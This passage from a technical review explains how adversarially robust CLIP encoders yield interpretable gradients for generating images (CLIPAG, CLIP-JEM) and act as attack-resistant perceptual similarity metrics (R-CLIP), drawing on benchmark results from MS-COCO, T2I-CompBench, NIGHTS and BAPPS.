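The loss contains only the cosine similarity. Other CLIP-based tools often add terms, for example to keep neighbouring pixels similar. Partway through the optimization, the picture already has most of its large shapes, and later updates mainly add detail.

Ganz and Elad call the method "generator-free", which is nearly right. The Gaussian mixture it starts from is a very crude image generator that supplies a rough layout of colours. But they also got meaningful pictures when starting from random noise, so the method does not depend on the mixture.

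Adding a style phrase such as "oil painting of", "a pencil drawing of", "a graffiti of" or "a childish cartoon of" to a prompt changed the whole look of the picture, even though the training images were mostly natural. This is some evidence that fine-tuning preserved CLIP's wide vocabulary.

### Results on MS-COCO

In a larger test, CLIPAG generated images for 30,000 MS-COCO captions. Its Inception Score was 18.7, slightly better than those of two text-to-image generators from 2021, DALL-E (17.9) and CogView (18.2). But its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) was 42.3, much worse than DALL-E's 27.5, CogView's 27.1 and the 12.2 of GLIDE, another 2021 generator. CLIPAG has about 150 million parameters, compared with 12 billion for DALL-E and 4 billion for CogView.

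Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifier showed the same split between Inception Score and FID. Their explanation, which probably applies here too, is that images made by gradient ascent on one network also tend to fool the classifier used to compute the Inception Score. A good FID is harder to achieve this way because it is computed by comparing the images with real photographs.

Ganz and Elad give a different reason for the poor FID: many of CLIPAG's pictures look like colourful cartoons. They suspect that words such as "magical" in a prompt encourage this. A good cartoon would worsen the FID even if it matched its caption perfectly, so the score can't be used to separate the effect of style from that of bad drawing. Some pictures were also badly drawn, and the paper's own examples of failure include "A bathroom with a shower and a sink" and an old woman on a bench raising her hand.

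CLIPAG's pictures also sometimes contain words from the prompt. A picture of a "vibrant fiesta" included an attempt to spell "fiesta", and one of a clock tower included "town" and "tower". Robust training did not cause this, since Frans and colleagues had already seen it with ordinary CLIP, which put letters resembling "Yeti" into a drawing of a yeti taking a selfie. CLIP's score rises when an image contains matching text, so following its gradient can add words to the image. A gradient that people can interpret easily can therefore still lead to the wrong image, by writing the name of a thing instead of depicting it.

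In shorter training runs, Ganz and Elad varied the network and the budget. All the versions produced satisfactory pictures by the researchers' own judgment:

- **ViT-B/16**, whose patches are half as wide as those of ViT-B/32, left visible artefacts. They think smaller patches encourage very fine changes to the image.
- **ConvNeXt** gave much more saturated colours than the Vision Transformers.
- **An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255** gave pictures much like those from the ℓ2 budget of 1.5, though the researchers found the ℓ2 ones more pleasing.

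The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on one architecture or one kind of budget. But the published comparison covers only five prompts, so the smaller differences may not hold in general.

### What a CLIP judge can and cannot show

None of these tests used human raters. Even the "preferred" column in the CLIPDraw table comes from the aesthetic model. CLIP models scored how well the pictures fit their prompts. There is good reason to distrust CLIP scores for images made by maximising a CLIP score.

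*VectorFusion* (2022) gives an example, also using a ViT-H/14 as the judge. It matched 77.3% of the drawings CLIPDraw made with ordinary CLIP to the right caption out of 128, but only 69.5% of single images from Stable Diffusion, a dedicated image generator. The paper calls CLIPDraw's scores artificially high and its drawings messy.

Scoring images with a model that played no part in making them is not a complete safeguard either. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) steered an image generator with the gradients of a specially trained CLIP and scored the results with a different, publicly released one. This raised the CLIP score far more than classifier-free guidance, which doesn't use CLIP, but people preferred the images made with classifier-free guidance. The reported ratings imply that those images would win about 62% of comparisons on matching the caption and 71% on realism.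 Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples that also fooled the second CLIP.

For *SVG-Score*, Cipriano, Zini and colleagues (2026) collected almost 13,000 human ratings of how well vector drawings match their captions. They fine-tuned three CLIP judges on vector graphics and trained another judge, a language model that accepts images, to predict the human ratings. The smallest CLIP judge, a ViT-B/32, gave CLIPDraw 31.8, about the same as the 31.6 it gave GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI language model. The judge trained on human ratings gave CLIPDraw only 1.33 out of 5, against 2.85 for GPT-5 nano. The size of the CLIP judge may matter, since the larger ViT-H/14 also scored CLIPDraw far below GPT-5 nano, at 18.7 against 35.2.

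CLIP is still somewhat useful for judging drawings. Cipriano and colleagues gave an unmodified ViT-H/14 pairs of drawings for the same caption, and its rankings matched people's 77% of the time. Most of the drawings were not made by optimising a CLIP score. But CLIP's scores barely changed when the researchers altered a number or reversed a spatial relation in the caption. Testing whether CLIP can match a drawing to its prompt among 100 different ones is therefore a coarse test. It may show that a drawing is related to a lighthouse, but not that there are two boats to the left of it.

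On this evidence, the comparison without augmented views is the most convincing part of the CLIPDraw table. Ordinary CLIP's drawings scored well with the model that guided them, but neither judge model recognised them, whereas both judges, which have different architectures, recognised many of CLIPAG's. Weaknesses that CLIP models share, as in GLIDE, could in principle explain CLIPAG's result, but probably not fully, because the subjects are visible in the published examples.

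The comparison with augmented views is also weaker because CLIPAG and the baseline may have used CLIP models trained on different data. Frans and colleagues built CLIPDraw on OpenAI's CLIP, while CLIPAG started from weights trained on LAION-2B. Both judge models were also trained on LAION data. If Ganz and Elad kept OpenAI's CLIP in the CLIPDraw baseline, as their description suggests, some of CLIPAG's advantage could come from sharing training data with the judge models.

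### How much the augmented views contribute

Augmented views are the older of the two remedies for bad gradients, and in the CLIPDraw table they beat robust training on every measure when each was used alone. With the ViT-H/14 judge, for example, augmented views raised the share of prompts found from 1% to 70%, while robust training raised it to 32%.

The original paper always used augmented views with the generator-free method, so its MS-COCO results don't show how well the gradients work alone. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) later trained a larger CLIPAG, based on ConvNeXt-Large, and generated images with and without the views. The FID was 47.6 with them and 82.0 without, which is worse than the 74.1 of StackGAN, an early text-to-image network. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 42.3 because the training data, budget and number of updates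 all differed.

Frans and colleagues tried optimising pixels directly with ordinary CLIP and augmented views, and after 250 steps got interesting textures but no coherent shapes. CLIPAG worked in much the same way with a robust CLIP and produced coherent shapes, which suggests that robust training adds something that augmented views don't. But CLIPAG used four times as many updates and a better starting image, and Ganz and Elad did not test ordinary CLIP with the same procedure. That missing comparison matters more now that *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) has produced varied pictures by optimisation from ordinary CLIP models.

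In the 2024 paper, Ganz and Elad write that CLIPAG's results are often unrealistic and rely heavily on augmented views. They take this as a sign that its gradients from a single view are not informative enough. Their next model, CLIP-JEM, used the same ConvNeXt-Large architecture and reached an FID of 26.7 without augmented views.

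## Training CLIP to score real images above generated ones (CLIP-JEM)

CLIPAG's adversarial training covers only slight changes to real photographs, so it does not lower the score of a garish or garbled picture that matches its prompt. For CLIP-JEM, Ganz and Elad had the model generate such pictures during training and learn to score them below real ones. They took this idea from energy-based models.

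### Energy-based models

An energy-based model is a function E that gives every possible image x a number, its energy. The lower the energy, the more probable the image:

p(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z.

Dividing by Z, the total of e^(−E) over all possible images, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z for images, but it cancels out of the ratio between two images' probabilities. An image with energy 2 is about 20 times (e³) as probable as one with energy 5. The gradient of the energy with respect to the pixels doesn't involve Z either, so following it downhill leads to more probable images. The usual sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes many small downhill steps and adds random noise at each one. Without the noise, the samples would collect at the peaks of the probability distribution.

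During training, the model generates samples this way, and each weight update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the samples. Once the samples resemble real images, the two effects cancel.

In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues showed that an ordinary classifier can serve as an energy function. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, before applying the softmax. They defined the energy of an image paired with a label as the negative of that label's logit. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so ordinary training doesn't constrain their overall level. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) uses this level to represent how probable the image itself is. On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network, and could generate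 images with an FID of 38.4. But JEMs are unstable to train, and according to Ganz and Elad they had worked well only on small datasets.

CLIP-JEM replaces the label with a caption. The energy of an image–text pair is minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

E(x, text) = −cos(φ(x), t).

In practice, CLIP-JEM uses the energy to rank images and searches for ones near the top. The formula can't be taken literally as a probability distribution. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, and the formula omits CLIP's logit scale, so no image could be more than e², or about 7.4, times as probable as another. Because arrays of random pixels vastly outnumber pictures, sampling exactly from this distribution would almost always produce noise.

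### The training loop

The text encoder again stays frozen, and each update of the image encoder takes five steps:

1. Draw a batch of captioned images from DataComp, a large web collection.
2. Attack the images and compute CLIPAG's adversarial loss, with an ℓ2 budget of 3, twice what Ganz and Elad used for CLIPAG.
3. Generate an image for each caption, starting from uniform random pixels and taking 50 gradient steps to improve the match. Add a little noise to the image before computing each gradient.
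4. Put the real and generated images into one pool and compute the energy loss. For each caption, a softmax turns the pool's similarity scores into probabilities, and the loss falls as the caption's own photograph becomes more probable.
5. Add the two losses, with a weight of 0.1 on the energy loss, and update the weights.

Suppose the caption "a red bus on a bridge" has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its photograph and 0.32 with the generated image. With a logit scale of 100 and only these two images in the pool, the photograph gets a probability of 12% and the energy loss is 2.1. If training changes the cosines to 0.31 and 0.28, the probability rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05. In actual training, the pool also contains the images for the other captions, so the model keeps learning which images match which text.

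Step 3 had to be fast, but SGLD needs hundreds of steps to produce a good sample. Earlier JEMs saved time by storing thousands of samples and refining them throughout training. That works with ten classes, but captions almost never repeat, so stored samples could rarely be reused. Ganz and Elad therefore replaced SGLD with AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value. Even so, training their largest model for 20,000 updates took ten days on eight GPUs.

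### What each loss contributes

The adversarial loss is meant to prevent a tiny change to a good photograph from sharply lowering its image–text score, and the energy loss is meant to prevent unrealistic images from scoring high. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) found a similar division in image classifiers. Adversarial training brought the energies of clean and attacked images closer together, while JEM training did the same for clean and generated images.

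Ganz and Elad trained CLIP briefly with the energy loss, the adversarial loss, or both, then generated pictures for 16 captions. The energy loss alone produced nothing meaningful. The adversarial loss alone gave meaningful but unrealistic pictures, and the combination gave the best ones. The pictures were judged only by eye, and the runs were short, so longer training with the energy loss alone might have done better.

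One plausible reason the energy loss needs the adversarial loss is that following a non-robust encoder's gradients from noise mostly produces more noise. The energy loss then teaches the encoder little beyond telling photographs from noise. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify a second reason for classifiers in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*. Adversarial training limits how steeply a network's outputs can change with the pixels. The gradients stayed bounded during energy training when they included it, but grew by orders of magnitude when they left it out.

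### Image quality

In the main test, CLIP-JEM generated images for 30,000 MS-COCO captions, starting from random pixels and taking 50 steps without augmented views. The baseline is the larger CLIPAG from the previous section, which differs from the ConvNeXt-Large version of CLIP-JEM only in lacking the energy loss. In the table, lower FID is better, and the cosine similarities are computed with a ViT-B/32 model and multiplied by 100.

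| Model | Image encoder | Parameters | Augmented views | FID | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG | ConvNeXt-Large | 200M | no | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG | ConvNeXt-Large | 200M | yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM | ViT-B/32 | 88M | no | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| CLIP-JEM | ConvNeXt-Base | 88M | no | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| CLIP-JEM | ConvNeXt-Large | 200M | no | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM | ConvNeXt-XXLarge | 846M | no | 23.4 | 33.5 |

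In the fairest comparison, between the two ConvNeXt-Large models without augmented views, the energy loss cut the FID by about two thirds. Adversarial training alone had produced gradients that people could interpret, but following them did not lead to realistic images, so interpretable gradients are weak evidence that a model has learned what real images look like.

Larger ConvNeXts did better, although most of the gain came between Base and Large. The largest matched an early latent diffusion model without guidance (23.3), but that diffusion model scored 12.6 with guidance.

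The Vision Transformer did 33.5 points worse than a ConvNeXt with the same number of parameters. Ganz and Elad suggest that convolutional networks have a better built-in bias for images, and they saw a grid pattern from the transformer's patches in the images it generated. But the transformer started from OpenAI's weights and the ConvNeXts from weights trained on LAION-2B, so the gap may not be entirely due to architecture.

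The transformer also had the highest cosine similarity in the table despite its poor FID. The CLIP model used to measure that similarity had the same ViT-B/32 architecture, so this may be another case of CLIP evaluation scores being too high for images made by maximising a CLIP score.

### Matching complicated prompts

T2I-CompBench tests whether a generator can combine several objects, properties and relations in one picture. CLIP-JEM's largest model averaged 0.400 across the benchmark's six categories, compared with 0.368 for Stable Diffusion 2. It also beat two methods designed to improve Stable Diffusion at this task, but not a third, Attend-and-Excite, which averaged 0.414.

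| Category | CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-XXLarge | Stable Diffusion 2 | Attend-and-Excite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.567 | 0.507 | 0.640 |
| Shape | 0.502 | 0.422 | 0.452 |
| Texture | 0.613 | 0.492 | 0.596 |
| Spatial relations | 0.084 | 0.134 | 0.146 |
| Other relations | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.311 |
| Complex prompts | 0.313 | 0.339 | 0.340 |

CLIP-JEM is good at giving objects the right properties, especially shape and texture. It is weak at placing one object to the left of another, which Ganz and Elad attribute to the original CLIP. Its small lead on other relations, such as "looking at", means little because the benchmark scores that category with CLIP. Model size hardly affected the results, and the Base model averaged 0.398.

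CLIP-JEM also tends to produce similar images for the same prompt. Most of the variation comes from the random starting pixels, because Ganz and Elad kept the noise during generation low for stability.

### How far the approach can go

Yin and colleagues combined adversarial and energy training in ImageNet classifiers and got much better images. They started with robust classifiers and added a loss that separates real images from generated ones. With a ConvNeXt-Large, the FID on ImageNet fell from 44.5 to 3.3, about level with VAR-d16, a dedicated generator from 2024. (FIDs on ImageNet and MS-COCO are not comparable.)

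The size of that improvement is misleading, though, because the 44.5 is the score of unaltered photographs. Yin and colleagues start generation from unrelated photographs, and the classifier without the energy loss did best with zero gradient steps. Their ResNet-50 gives a more informative comparison. The energy loss lowered its FID from 15.1 to 6.9 and left robust accuracy at 40.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 64.9% to 61.3%. Allowing more generation steps during training improved the FID to 5.3 but reduced clean accuracy to 56.0%.

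Starting from photographs also makes the task easier. In a CIFAR-10 test, training and generating from photographs gave an FID of 7.6, compared with 12.0 from random noise. These classifiers work with a fixed list of classes, so it is unclear whether the same method would do as well with free text.

Dedicated image generators are now far more capable than CLIP-JEM. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image produces pictures of up to 4096 by 4096 pixels in four to six seconds, renders text in several languages and can keep up to five characters consistent across images. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). CLIP-JEM's largest model takes a similar 4.5 seconds per picture on a single GPU, but its pictures are only as large as a CLIP encoder's input, a few hundred pixels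 across. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks the dedicated models by people's votes, but CLIP-JEM has no comparable human ratings.

### Guiding other generators

CLIP-JEM can also steer a generator that already makes realistic images. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in steps, predicting the finished image x̂₀ at each step. Ganz and Elad took diffusion models trained on ImageNet without text and adjusted each prediction towards a prompt:

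x̂₀ ← x̂₀ + s · ∇cos(φ(x̂₀), t),

where the gradient is with respect to the predicted image and s sets the strength of the guidance. The diffusion model then continues from the adjusted prediction. With 25 steps, this turned generators that took no text into ones that followed prompts. The evidence consists of example pictures, shown next to unguided ones from the same starting noise, with no scores and no comparison with ordinary CLIP as the guide.

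When used with CLIPDraw and VQGAN+CLIP, the two older tools from the CLIPAG experiments, CLIP-JEM gave recognisable results without augmented views, while ordinary CLIP did not. These results looked about as good as ordinary CLIP's with augmented views, so using CLIP-JEM would avoid the extra computation of processing many copies of each image.

Some kinds of steering don't require robust training. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) uses ordinary CLIP as an energy function to steer image generators away from unsafe content. The generator already makes the image realistic, so CLIP only has to push it towards or away from a concept.

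### Scoring how well an image fits a text

Ganz and Elad also tested whether CLIP-JEM is more robust than ordinary CLIP to adversarial attacks when scoring edited images. They used a ViT-B/32 and TEdBench, a set of photographs with requested edits. A good score should rank the edits made by Imagic, a strong editing model, above the unedited photographs, and both above noise. The attacks lowered the scores of Imagic's edits and raised the others, with a perturbation limit of 2/255.

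| Input | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic's edit | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited photograph | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

*FoCLIP* (2025) notes that even well-matched pairs typically score no more than about 0.3 with ordinary CLIP. The attack therefore raised noise to the score of a good match and the unedited photographs above it. CLIP-JEM kept the right order, but the average margin by which it scored Imagic's edits above the unedited photographs shrank from 0.021 to 0.009. This margin is so small that the order may well have reversed for some individual pairs.

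The attack was also no stronger than those used in training. Changing every value of a 224×224 image by 2/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 3.0, which is the limit used in CLIP-JEM's training. The test did not measure how a larger attack would affect the score.

In a second test, Ganz and Elad blended Imagic's edits with increasing amounts of random noise. Ordinary CLIP gave the noisier versions higher scores than the clean ones until noise made up roughly half of the mixture, while CLIP-JEM's score fell as the noise increased. CLIP-JEM was therefore better at detecting this kind of damage, but it had already been trained to give low scores to images generated from the same kind of noise. Blur, compression and misshapen hands would be a harder test of its sensitivity to image quality.

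## Robust CLIP as a measure of visual similarity

CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM use the image encoder to compare images with text. The same encoder can also compare two images, which makes it easier to test against human perception because people can say directly which pictures look alike. A perceptual metric scores how similar two images look and is meant to agree with such judgments.

### Turning embeddings into distances

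Croce and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of two images' embeddings and convert it into a distance:

d(x₁, x₂) = √(1 − cos(φ(x₁), φ(x₂))).

If both embeddings are scaled to length 1, d is their Euclidean distance divided by √2. The square root ensures that d satisfies the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two images never exceed the sum of their distances to a third. Without it, three embeddings at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees would violate the inequality, since the two smaller distances would be 0.5 each and the largest would be 1.5. Strictly, d is a pseudometric, because two different images can have a distance of 0.

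The usual test of a similarity metric is two-alternative forced choice (2AFC). People look at a reference image and two candidates, and pick the candidate that looks more similar to the reference. The metric picks the candidate at the smaller distance from the reference. Its accuracy is the percentage of choices that match people's, and random guessing would score 50%.

Suppose the reference shows a red mug. Candidate A is a red mug from a slightly higher angle, candidate B is a blue mug, and people choose A. If the reference has a cosine of 0.85 with A and 0.80 with B, the distances are 0.39 and 0.45, so the metric ranks A closer, which matches the human choice. An attacker then changes each pixel value of the reference by at most 4/255. If the cosines become 0.79 and 0.82, the distances are 0.46 and 0.42, and the metric ranks B closer even though the reference looks the same to a person.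 Robust accuracy is the share of trials that the metric still gets right under attack.

### Two collections of human judgments

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets that test different kinds of similarity. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) introduced one of them, NIGHTS, in *DreamSim*. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets of pictures, each from a single prompt, such as one for an image of a mug. The pictures in a triplet therefore show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, number of items or shape.

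Online workers judged the triplets over ten rounds, and a triplet stayed in the dataset only while its votes were unanimous. About 20,000 triplets remained, with an average of seven votes each. This filtering makes the answers reliable and a score of 100% possible. It also removes the four fifths of triplets on which people disagreed, so NIGHTS can't be used to test metrics on ambiguous comparisons. The test set has about 2,100 triplets, so a score near 90% has a sampling error of a little over one percentage point in either direction.

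*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced BAPPS, a dataset that tests similarity at a lower level. The task is to judge which of two distorted versions of a 64 by 64 pixel image patch is closer to the original. Some distortions are traditional, such as noise, blur and compression, and others come from neural networks. The dataset also includes the output of real programs that enlarge images, sharpen blurred video, add colour or generate missing video frames. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to limit the influence of an image's meaning.

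Five people judged each BAPPS test example, and the dataset records how they split. A metric's score on an example is the share of people who agree with it, so a metric that matches the majority in a 4–1 split scores 80%. A randomly chosen person would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on average on that example. Across the six test sets, people scored 73.9% by this measure. A metric that always matched the majority would score higher, so the human figure is not an upper limit. Croce and colleagues do not state their scoring rule for BAPPS, so comparisons between their results and the human figure are approximate.

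### Earlier metrics and their weaknesses

Zhang and colleagues also introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which became the most widely used perceptual metric. LPIPS runs both images through a convolutional network such as AlexNet, an early image classifier, and compares the activations at several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales each image's activations to unit length, multiplies each channel by a learned weight, and takes the squared distance between the two results. It then averages these distances over positions and sums the averages across layers. Training on human judgments can be limited to the channel weights, which leaves the network unchanged.

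Even without learned weights, AlexNet's features scored 68.9% on BAPPS, compared with 63.2% for plain pixel distance. On NIGHTS, though, Fu and colleagues measured only 70.7% for LPIPS. Whole-image embeddings scored much higher, with 83.1% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP and 90.1% for DINO.

DreamSim, Fu and colleagues' own metric, joins the embeddings of DINO and two CLIP models into one vector. This ensemble scored 90.8% on NIGHTS without further training. They then tuned it on the NIGHTS training set using LoRA, which trains small added matrices, here equal to about 0.67% of each model's parameters. The loss penalises a triplet unless the candidate people rejected is at least 0.05 farther from the reference than the one they chose. Tuning raised the score to 96.2%.

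DreamSim is as easy to attack as ordinary CLIP. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered images in ways people could not notice, and DreamSim placed the altered images as far from the originals as pictures of entirely different things.

The same group had already tried to make LPIPS robust in *R-LPIPS* (2023) by adversarially training the channel weights while leaving AlexNet unchanged. This training can only reweight features that are themselves easy to attack. The method also gives no guarantee against attacks stronger than those its developers tried.

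LipSim comes with a guarantee because its network is 1-Lipschitz: changing the input by a Euclidean length ε moves the output by at most ε. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained the network to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet, then tuned it on NIGHTS. LipSim measures the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

The guarantee follows in a few steps. Let f be the network, with outputs of length 1, and let A be the candidate closer to the reference x. The gap between the two distances is

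f(x) · (f(A) − f(B)).

A perturbation of length ε moves f(x) by at most ε, so it can reduce the gap by at most ε · ‖f(A) − f(B)‖. The choice of A is therefore safe against every perturbation of the reference up to the radius

R = gap / ‖f(A) − f(B)‖.

In the mug example, the gap is 0.05. If the embeddings of A and B are 0.5 apart, the certified radius is 0.1. The radius can't exceed 1, because f(x) has length 1 and so the gap can't be larger than the distance between the two embeddings. An ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 can have a length of about 6.1, far more than any radius LipSim can certify. LipSim may still resist such attacks in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

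### What robust training does to the scores

Croce and colleagues took a simpler approach, using the R-CLIP encoders described earlier as metrics without training them on similarity judgments. The table gives accuracy in percent on unchanged images and under two attacks on the reference image, an ℓ∞ attack with radius 4/255 and an ℓ2 attack with radius 3. The encoders were fine-tuned only against ℓ∞ attacks.

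| Image encoder | Robust training | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, ℓ∞ | NIGHTS, ℓ2 | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, ℓ∞ | BAPPS, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | no | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| | TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 26.8 | 15.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | no | 85.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 69.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | FARE | 91.1 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 20.3 | 16.5 |
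| | TeCoA | 91.0 | 79.1 | 79.7 | 74.1 | 29.2 | 27.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | no | 85.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | FARE | 90.6 | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.1 | 19.3 | 8.7 |
| | TeCoA | 91.9 | 79.4 | 77.1 | 74.0 | 27.8 | 19.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | no | 81.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | FARE | 87.2 | 65.4 | 52.2 | 73.2 | 14.2 | 4.9 |
| | TeCoA | 89.1 | 74.9 | 72.1 | 74.0 | 21.5 | 12.1 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | no | 90.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 71.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
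| | FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 | 18.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | no | 85.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | FARE | 88.4 | 70.3 | 65.7 | 73.5 | 18.4 | 7.2 |

Robust training unexpectedly raised CLIP's clean accuracy by 3 to 7 points on NIGHTS and by 5 to 8 points on BAPPS, for every architecture and with both methods. The same fine-tuning had lowered these encoders' zero-shot classification accuracy on 13 datasets by 11 to 24 points.

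Robust training brought the encoders' scores closer together. On NIGHTS, DINO was already the best of the ordinary encoders and gained only 0.7 points, which is within the sampling error, while the weakest, CLIP ViT-L/14, gained as much as any other. On BAPPS, the ordinary encoders ranged from 65.6% to 71.5% and the robust ones only from 73.2% to 74.4%. The robust scores are all close to the human figure of 73.9%, so the differences between them probably mean little.

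TeCoA was more robust than FARE in every comparison and usually had slightly higher clean accuracy. In classification outside ImageNet, however, FARE kept more clean accuracy. FARE also does better at searching a collection for similar images.

### After tuning on human judgments

Croce and colleagues then tuned the encoders on NIGHTS with LoRA, following DreamSim's recipe and using only clean images. The next table compares the results with the earlier metrics. All the R-CLIP and ordinary CLIP models in the table use ConvNeXt-B, and "tuned" means tuned on NIGHTS.

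| Metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, ℓ∞ | NIGHTS, ℓ2 | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, ℓ∞ | BAPPS, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim ensemble, tuned | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| LipSim, before its own tuning | 86.6 | 8.6 | 26.5 | 74.2 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 5.8 | 15.1 |
| CLIP, tuned | 95.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
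| R-CLIP-F, tuned | 95.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 | 20.1 |
| R-CLIP-T, tuned | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 29.2 | 20.0 |
| R-DINO-F, tuned | 95.0 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 25.8 | 25.5 |

(The paper's summary table gives different BAPPS results under attack for the most robust LipSim. The figures here are the averages from its breakdown by test set.)

Without tuning, R-CLIP-T scores 92.3% on NIGHTS with one encoder, while the DreamSim ensemble scores 90.8% with three. With tuning, the ensemble leads by about one percentage point. That lead is probably real, although scores ranged from 95.1% to 96.3% when Fu and colleagues repeated the tuning with five random seeds. Under attack, R-CLIP-T is far ahead, scoring 87.2% to DreamSim's 0.5%.

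Tuning also removed robust training's advantage on clean NIGHTS images, where ordinary CLIP reached 95.4%. The ordinary encoder must therefore already contain the information people use to judge these images, but its raw cosine similarity gives that information too little weight. When Croce and colleagues froze the encoders and trained only a small network on top, R-CLIP-T kept its advantage, scoring 94.5% compared with 90.2% for ordinary CLIP.

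Surprisingly, tuning on clean images made R-CLIP more robust, raising R-CLIP-F's score under the ℓ∞ attack from 74.3% to 85.6%. Croce and colleagues speculate that tuning lets the metric rely on a few task-relevant features, most of which robust training has already made hard to attack. The tuning loss may also help by widening the gap between the two candidates' distances, so an attack has to change the embedding more to reverse their order. For this reason, Ghazanfari and colleagues used a similar loss to tune LipSim. But a wider gap isn't enough, since tuned CLIP still scored 0% under attack.

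### Checks on the attacks

High robust accuracy can mean that the attack was too weak. The main tests used 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. To check for this, Croce and colleagues ran longer attacks on the untuned ConvNeXt-B trained with FARE. Under the ℓ∞ attack, its accuracy was 74.3% after both 50 and 1,000 steps. Under the ℓ2 attack, it fell slightly, from 66.1% after 100 steps to 65.6% after 1,000.

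More steps would not help if the model's gradients were misleading, a problem known as gradient masking. The researchers therefore followed APGD with Square Attack, which uses no gradients and instead makes random changes, keeping those that work. It found no further failures in 5,000 queries per image. Another check on R-CLIP-T showed that accuracy fell to zero once the budget was large enough, as it should if the attack works properly.

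These checks make the NIGHTS results fairly convincing for attacks on the reference image. The tests did not cover attacks on one of the candidates, or on all three images at once. The results are also empirical, so a better attack could still lower the scores.

### Why did clean accuracy rise?

Croce and colleagues suggest an explanation based on robust features, which are patterns that a small perturbation cannot erase or reverse. They expect adversarial training to suppress non-robust features and emphasise robust ones, which they think are more closely related to an image's meaning.

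This could also explain why the same training hurts classification. In Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem, a robust classifier loses accuracy because it ignores useful features. In a similarity test, features that people cannot see may only add noise to the cosine similarity, in which case removing them does no harm.

The support for this hypothesis is indirect. Croce and colleagues point to the readable gradients of robust classifiers, and to findings that robust networks, like people, rely more on shape than on texture. They did not measure how much R-CLIP relies on shape, and they leave the reasons for its success to future work.

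FARE's gains must come from training on perturbed images, not from the extra training on ImageNet alone, whose class names account for about 55% of the categories in NIGHTS. Croce and colleagues did not run a control with ordinary ImageNet fine-tuning, but for FARE the result is easy to predict. Without an attack, its loss starts at zero and the encoder has nothing to learn. Random noise might have helped too, and nobody tested that control either, so the gains don't show that the perturbations had to be adversarial.

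The missing control matters more for TeCoA because, without the attack, TeCoA is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which would change the encoder and might improve the metric by itself. But familiarity with the ImageNet categories is unlikely to explain much of the gain. TeCoA improved ConvNeXt-B's accuracy slightly more on the NIGHTS triplets from other categories, from 86.1% to 91.4%, than on those from the ImageNet categories.

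Another possibility is that CLIP had become too good at classification to measure visual similarity well. Zhang and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with better features for classification also tended to match human similarity judgments more closely. Fu and colleagues cite later work in which this relationship no longer held as vision models improved. If this happened with CLIP, almost any training that reduced its classification accuracy might improve it as a similarity metric.

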